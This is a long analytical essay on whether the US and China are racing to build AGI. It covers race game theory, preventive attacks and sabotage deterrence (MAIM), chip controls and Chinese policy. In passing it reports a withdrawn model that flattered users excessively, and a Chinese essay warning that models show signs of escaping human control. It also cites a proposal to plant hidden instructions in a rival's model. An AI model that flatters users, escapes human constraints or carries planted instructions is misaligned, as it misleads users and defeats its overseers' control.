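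One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is to make any developer post a large bond before deployment and forfeit it if the AI lacks an independent safety certificate. The bond would have to be twice each side's loss from ruin to offset the damage fully, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much. Smaller bonds might restrain companies, but no authority could collect one from a superpower.

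The other option is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the state that came second would have to receive about 47 percent of AGI's value for the first state to wait as long as the two sides' combined interests required. The winner would also have to honor this bargain after winning, when a decisive strategic advantage could let it keep everything.

### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

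Fear of a rival whose progress is hidden can start an unnecessary race. Albert Einstein urged the American government to look into atomic weapons, but later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Formal models only partly support the natural conclusion that rivals should share information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model in which teams differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds AI first. The fewer precautions that team took, the more likely a disaster is.

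In a hypothetical race between two bitter enemies, each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. Skill is worth up to two points, and dropping every precaution is worth one. If neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 percent. If each also knows the other's, the risk is 42 percent.

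A team that doesn't know where it stands may well be ahead, so it has reason not to spoil a likely victory by being careless, while a team that knows it is weak has less to lose. Two teams that know they are close will each drop precautions to get past the other. If the rivalry is mild and skill counts for little, however, complete openness is safer than partial knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the risk under complete ignorance rises from zero to 60 percent.

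In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so add a measure of how decisive a lead is. A lead of half a point might give a 62 percent chance of winning where luck matters a great deal, and more than 99 percent where it matters little.

When states can see each other's capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads decide the race. The warning about openness from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies to a special case, but that case may be the relevant one for AGI, because people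 who expect AI to improve itself rapidly also expect small leads to be decisive.

The danger of a race also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. According to earlier work that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a race between bitter enemies is riskier when one is far ahead.

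The effect of openness can also change over time. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind can take time to test its systems. Near the end, the weaker state could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system.

### Ambiguity or speed?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether governments should want a faster race. Both have papers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

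Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress towards AGI would shorten this dangerous period.

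AGI might then help keep the peace. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its economy. If several governments ran such simulations on similar assumptions, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they disagreed on other matters. Kreps accepts that a flawed simulation could mislead leaders who trusted it too much.

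Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, replies that speed itself causes the damage, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners. In 2025, the three leading American AI companies all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. RAND experts judged that the companies were years away from being able to stop skilled government hackers, though the companies expected extremely capable systems within months or years.

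Companies may have shortened testing partly because they had become more experienced. Brundage argues that better testing would have caught more of the known faults before release, yet the companies kept releasing models with such faults. The failures of these commercial products were mostly embarrassing, but Brundage expects the same habits to carry over to military systems, where automated forces on two sides might escalate a clash before anyone could step in.

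The game-theory models cannot settle this dispute. Nearly all of them are built on Brundage's premise that going faster adds risk, and none includes the harm from a long period of uncertainty, which worries Kreps. Adding this harm to RAND's model would make restraint less attractive. If it exceeded the harm from haste, racing would be better for both sides.

Whether Kreps or Brundage is right depends on three assumptions, one of which is how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years. If a faster race cut 20 years of suspicion to 10, that might be worth some extra risk. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Brundage forecasts, a faster race would remove perhaps a year of ambiguity, along with much of the remaining time for testing. Progress in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast much better.

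Another question is whether governments and companies could still follow each other's progress in a fast race. Kreps assumes they could, through published test results, estimates of computing power and descriptions of new models. But competition gives them reasons to hide this information. Anthropic's redactions from METR's 2026 assessment are one example. The collection's editors write that the dispute will probably depend partly on whether competition makes openness less likely, even after AGI arrives.

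The remaining assumption, that AGI's arrival would end the uncertainty, might hold if AGI appeared in one recognisable step. If AGI arrived gradually, as CNAS thinks possible, a faster race would give governments more to misjudge and less time to check their guesses.

On all three points, the evidence up to late 2026 favours Brundage. Kreps's case for openness is stronger than the case for speed and does not depend on it, since companies and governments could publish more about their progress without moving faster. But Kreps concedes that openness also has a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may fall behind.

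## Could the prospect of a breakthrough lead to sabotage or war?

A government that expects to lose a technology race can speed up, or it can try to stop its rival by force. A preventive attack aims to keep a rival from growing stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack tries to stop an assault that seems imminent. States have made preventive attacks on several nuclear programmes, and some analysts expect attacks on AI projects too.

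### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state's promises are hard to believe, so a rival that expects to decline may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

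In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a territory worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who holds it in both. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.2 chance later, and it would lose 0.1 by fighting. Its expected gain from fighting now is therefore 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

The rising state can offer at most the whole territory, worth 1, to keep the peace in the first period. In the second period it will concede only what the declining state could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than it expects from attacking in the first period, so it attacks.

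If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, the rising state can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.5, from fighting. Both states would do better with a settlement that gave the declining state 1.35 and the rising state 0.65. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.35 in the second period, when the declining state could extract only 0.1 by threatening war, and the declining state has no reason to believe that the rising state would do so.

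| Case | Fighting now | Best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later chance of victory 0.2, war costs 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Fight |
| Later chance of victory 0.5, war costs 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| Later chance of victory 0.2, war costs 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

With these odds today, peace is the better choice if either the later chance of victory or the cost of war exceeds 0.4. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a shift in power can cause war in this way only if it is both large and fast. If the shift is slow, the rising state can make up for each step with a concession. The last row of the table resembles a dispute with a nuclear power. The declining state gets nothing in the second period because nobody believes it would fight then, but war now would be even worse.

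In the example, victory settles the matter permanently, but an air strike on a reactor or laboratory may only delay the shift, and the attacker then has to decide whether to strike again.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States knew that the Soviet Union would eventually end its nuclear monopoly, and several air force officers and public figures favoured attacking first. President Truman's advisers rejected the idea in NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950, partly because they thought many Americans would find it repugnant and doubted that it would work. A Pentagon study had estimated in 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. American intelligence had also expected the monopoly to last longer. In September 1949, three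 weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

China's nuclear programme worried President Kennedy enough that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little and that an attack might only delay the programme. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. It used uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead.

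In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the strike pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much better-funded weapons programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria had a more lasting effect, because Syria never rebuilt it.

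In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. American estimates of how long this set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The two countries attacked again in 2026, in a wider war with aims beyond the nuclear programme. Iran struck back across the Gulf, and in March it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

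None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and in each case the attacker thought it could withstand the retaliation. Most of the attacks achieved little beyond delay. The United States refrained from attacking the Soviet Union largely because the war would have been terrible, and from attacking China largely because it expected China to remain much weaker. A government that believed a rival's AGI would leave it defenceless would still have reason to fear a terrible war, but it could no longer expect the rival to remain much weaker.

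### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Since each side knows this, each should hold back from the most threatening kinds of development. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

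The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. A state might finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to make such threats whatever anyone recommends. They want governments to make the threats more orderly by discussing red lines, agreeing on the steps of escalation and allowing inspections.

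Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival's project succeeded. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison also shows the weakness of the idea, since years of threats did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran could not threaten American cities in return.

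### Would threats of sabotage work?

A state cannot threaten a dangerous project it has not detected. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites. Even if a rival found the machines, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on AI companies, most of which have lax security. Spies may learn a lot, but a government relying on public information would probably have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

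Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a credible threat to get inspections. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Abecassis therefore shares the three writers' aim of stopping dangerous projects but objects to their method.

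Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can replace a corrupted version with an earlier one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. AI chips spread across many buildings and run by different companies would be harder to destroy. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

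Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are huge and too hot to bury easily, and that hardening them would take time and money a developer could have spent on research. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that an attacker could plant hidden instructions in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then no longer trust the model with military work. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across the United States and set AI back by years, but the attacker would risk nuclear war.

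The most likely result of a covert attack is delay, which can reverse the positions of close rivals. Suppose that one country is six months behind and sets the leader back by nine months. The attacker is now three months ahead, and the victim has the same reason to sabotage it. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, so a state that used sabotage would probably have to accept limits on its own projects too.

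Critics mainly doubt that states could agree on a threshold for attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI automates research gradually, and a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that AI systems that are better at general programming are also better at AI research, so a red line around automated research would cover ordinary commercial products. If the line instead allowed everything short of full automation, a rival might have only days or weeks to respond.

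Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence, and argue that threats can work without exact thresholds. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas much of the progress towards automated AI research happens inside companies. By December 2026, no government had publicly treated the acceleration at Anthropic as grounds for an attack. Events so far look more like the series of small steps that critics describe than the crossing of a line that rivals would recognise.

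Finally, the attacker has to keep the conflict limited. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. China might therefore fear a nuclear war more than the chance of American dominance. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), also warn that bad intelligence could prompt a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly right, but a government that has planned for sabotage and publicly staked its reputation on it may find it harder to wait for better information.

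Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make another objection, which applies even if all four premises hold. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having an enemy destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10, and a rival's sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ending it. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, while stopping is worth nothing. With these numbers, the threat deters the state only if sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed or brings further punishment.

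Abecassis expects states to threaten that further punishment against targets outside AI, which would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They argue that threats tied to the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones, and that early sabotage would show how serious the attacker was. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the original forecast that states would prevent each other's bids for dominance.

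### How likely is a preventive attack?

In December 2025, Delaney put rough numbers on the forecast. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60 percent likely to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or force, and if that happened, he thought the United States 60 percent likely to back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions, that delay requires only the first two steps, which makes its chance 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. All three inputs are Delaney's personal judgements.

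In the RAND working paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They consider how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The likely effectiveness of an attack and the attacker's likely losses both weigh against war between nuclear powers. How power would shift is less certain. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that comes second has time to catch up, which weakens the case for attacking.

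Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual worry, that China would strike the United States before it could build AGI. One plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and can attack from a position of strength. However, the United States had a similar monopoly on nuclear weapons in the 1940s and did not attack to preserve it.

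Preventive war appeals most to leaders who expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from this that officials who understand how powerful AI might become could prepare for it better but might also be readier to attack. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose executives often warn governments about how powerful AI might become. MAIM has the same problem, because states would threaten sabotage only if they believed the stakes were enormous, and that belief would also make them more willing to go to war.

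Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless computing, and think policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be greater if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take the same risk to avoid permanent domination. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that such domination is easy to exaggerate, because armed forces adapt quickly to whatever an enemy introduces.

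Some American analysts are already discussing attacks on Chinese AI projects. In his CNAS study, Jacob Stokes writes that if China were close to building AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the system. US agencies would have to plan which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a wider war. Chinese planners can read these proposals, which give them a reason to hide or protect their computers.

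An attack on AI infrastructure may be more likely to come during a war that began for other reasons. Iran bombed the Amazon data centres during a war, when the threshold for hitting another target was already low. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that once the United States and China were fighting there, attacks on data centres on American soil would seem less outlandish.

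### How could the leader make an attack less attractive?

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project.

- **Protection** makes an attack less likely to succeed. The owner can conceal facilities, harden them or keep spare capacity elsewhere.
- **Threats of punishment** raise the price of an attack. They work best against missile strikes, whose origin is obvious, and poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations that the victim cannot trace.
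- **Reassurance and reward** make peace more attractive. The leader might share technology, for example, or let rivals see more of what it is doing.

Burdette and Demelash favour protecting data centres by dispersing and hardening them, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would go further and prepare the United States to withstand whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes resilience, assurance and mutual restraint instead of threats.

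This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney observes that a government preferring MAIM might even leave its data centres open to foreign spies and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The disagreement is about timing. Finished defences would make an attack pointless, but they take years to build, and a rival watching the work might conclude that it had to strike before they were finished. This is the commitment problem again. Spare capacity spread through ordinary commercial data centres would cause less alarm than a new bunker.

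Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the hardest case for reassurance, where the United States alone has AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They ask how it could convince rivals beforehand that it would not use AI in this way. They argue that doing so would serve American interests, because the United States would lose heavily in a preventive war even if it won.

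A country's promises become less reliable as its power grows. First, a penalty that would restrain it today may be trivial to it later. A government might stake its reputation or a large sum of money on keeping its word, but a state that dominated the world would have little need for other countries' goodwill, and rapid growth could make the sum look small. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promises as a peaceful one and wait until it could safely break them. Second, Patell and Guest point out that intentions change. A president who makes a sincere promise eventually leaves office, and success may tempt even a leader who stays to break it.

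These problems limit the usual remedy, which international relations scholars call tying hands. A government makes a public commitment so that voters and allies will punish it for backing out. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments normally enforce promises by threatening to withhold future cooperation, but that threat matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation. Rivals also might not trust a government promise to stay out of private laboratories. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the successes of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

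Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, such as training AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney suggests that such an AI could also block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. A rival would have to check that the system had the rule and that nobody kept another version without it, but developers cannot yet prove either. Patell and Guest think credible restraint might be possible even in the hardest case, but only with a combination of several measures and some technical breakthroughs.

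The task is easier if the rival is unsure what will happen. In the example of the two states, suppose the declining state might not decline. If its chance of victory stays at 0.7, it can demand 0.6 in the second period, and peace is worth up to 1.6 to it. If it does decline, peace is worth 1.1. Fighting now is worth 1.3 either way, so it should attack only if it thinks it is more than 60 percent likely to decline.

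A rival of the United States might doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. If the rival thought each step 90 percent likely given the ones before, the combined chance would be 73 percent, and in this example it would attack. If it thought each step 80 percent likely, the combined chance would be 51 percent, and it would not attack. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war even if some suspicion remained. The reassurance might not need to be permanent, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

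## Are the United States and China racing to build AGI?

In a race, each country bases its pace on its rival's. Two countries can therefore both invest heavily in AI without racing, if each would invest as much without the other.

Four kinds of evidence would point to a race for AGI in particular. Leaders would say they want to build it first. Both countries would put more money and chips into the most advanced models than into everyday uses of AI. Each government would respond to the other's advances by speeding up or by trying to slow its rival down. Governments or companies would take risks they would otherwise avoid. Stated aims are the weakest evidence, since leaders can easily exaggerate or hide them.

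### What American leaders want to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Commission can only advise, and private companies still do most of the work on AGI. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

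The Trump administration also talks of a race but is less sure what would count as winning. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, which would make the race mainly a competition for customers. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

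On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). His use of the rivalry with China as a reason to resist a slowdown is the clearest sign of American willingness to trade safety for speed.

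Nine days later, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology, not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He signed an order making the change on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name covers all AI, so it does not mean that the government has made superintelligence its goal.

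Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That is about 18 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Much of the AI spending will pay for data centres that serve ordinary customers. The same chips can train a more advanced model or answer office workers' questions, and the companies would have commercial reasons to buy them even if China had no AI industry.

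### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are better evidence of a race, because they cost American companies sales and make sense only as a response to a rival. Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
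| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip |
| By May 2026 | It approves sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese AI firms |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

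Before the last change, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the new rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments.

As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, whereas leading American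 companies have trained models on 100,000 chips or more. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings. Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The policy as a whole is less consistent than the November rule suggests, because Washington is trying to stay ahead of China while also making money from it. A government convinced that AGI would settle the balance of power would hardly sell its rival the H200. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H200 as second-tier and the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military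 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

### What Beijing is aiming for

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Chan (2026) describes a "full-stack" approach, from chips to finished applications. The main policy is the AI+ plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its targets are 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. This thinking resembles Jeffrey Ding's advice that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely.

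Transformer points out that China's AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. The government also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in one project, which it would probably have to do to catch up with the largest American efforts.

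The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that studies China, reads the same policies very differently. It traces official interest in frontier breakthroughs to a 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Beijing and several provinces began writing AGI into local programmes in 2020, and Jamestown argues that the AI+ plan then tied "AGI-linked" targets to national modernisation. The plan does not use the term AGI, so this argument depends on treating its targets for AI agents and similar systems as steps towards AGI. Jamestown argues more persuasively that the leadership expects advanced research and everyday use to help each other, so emphasising one does not show that it is neglecting the other.

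Some Chinese scientists go further and see everyday use as the way to reach AGI. They doubt that feeding more text and computing power into language models will be enough, and expect general intelligence to come from "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. American Affairs notes that this idea has entered high-level documents, though the view of AI as a technology like electricity probably has more influence. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes that city's AGI projects, which expose AI to real-world problems. A factory robot in Wuhan could therefore be evidence of either a practical industrial policy or an attempt to reach AGI by a different path.

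Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. China's approach involves several ministries, dozens of provincial programmes and a private technology industry, which need not share a single aim.

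China's treatment of American chips also suggests that Beijing is preparing for a long contest, in which having its own supply would be safer. In May 2026, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described how Beijing was holding up purchases of the H200 even though Chinese AI firms badly wanted more computing power. Officials concerned about security feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, while others wanted faster development. Six months later, Bessent reported few Chinese orders and judged China's own chips to be "probably many years behind". If Beijing had expected AGI to decide the contest within a year or two, it would probably have bought every chip it could.

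Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhipu hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. These companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. The gap is also wide among much larger companies. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average that the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

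### Chinese warnings about losing control

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay argued that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said it contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

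Chinese concern about AI risks predated the warning. In February, state media published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). By September, policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and on 3 November the economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported.

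None of this amounts to a decision to slow down. The *Qiushi* essay does not call for one, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. When Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. Lizzi Lee, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, reports that they then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone and transport networks stayed exposed. She expects Beijing to respond with both new rules and faster development of its own AI agents.

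Chinese official statements treat control of AI more seriously than Trump's remarks in Ireland did. But a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, and talk of caution is weak evidence of restraint until a government holds back something it could have built. As far as is publicly known, China has not yet faced that choice with the most advanced AI systems.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

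Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, then measures how long a Chinese model takes to match a score first reached by an American one. Early in 2026, Epoch put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. By the end of the year, some estimates put the gap at about 90 days, the figure Reuters heard during the dispute over cryptography research.

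These figures compare only the models that companies release. Suppose an American company keeps a new model to itself for three months before launching it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one three months after the launch, as soon as it is ready. The public gap is three months, but the real one is six. The METR study of Anthropic found that much of the recent acceleration was visible only in unreleased models.

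A shorter time gap also does not always mean that a rival is catching up. If the pace of progress has doubled, Chinese models that go from six months behind to three are still just as far behind in ability.

Chinese laboratories stay close despite having fewer chips, partly because they use them efficiently and partly because they can learn from the leader. American companies accuse some of them of "distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers. A laboratory that depends on this method can follow closely for years but will struggle to overtake, because it needs a better model to copy. The United States has a much larger lead in how many copies of a model it could run than in test scores, and that capacity would matter a great deal if AGI were to replace millions of workers. However, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts China ahead in robotics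 and other physical uses of AI.

### Could talk of a race create one?

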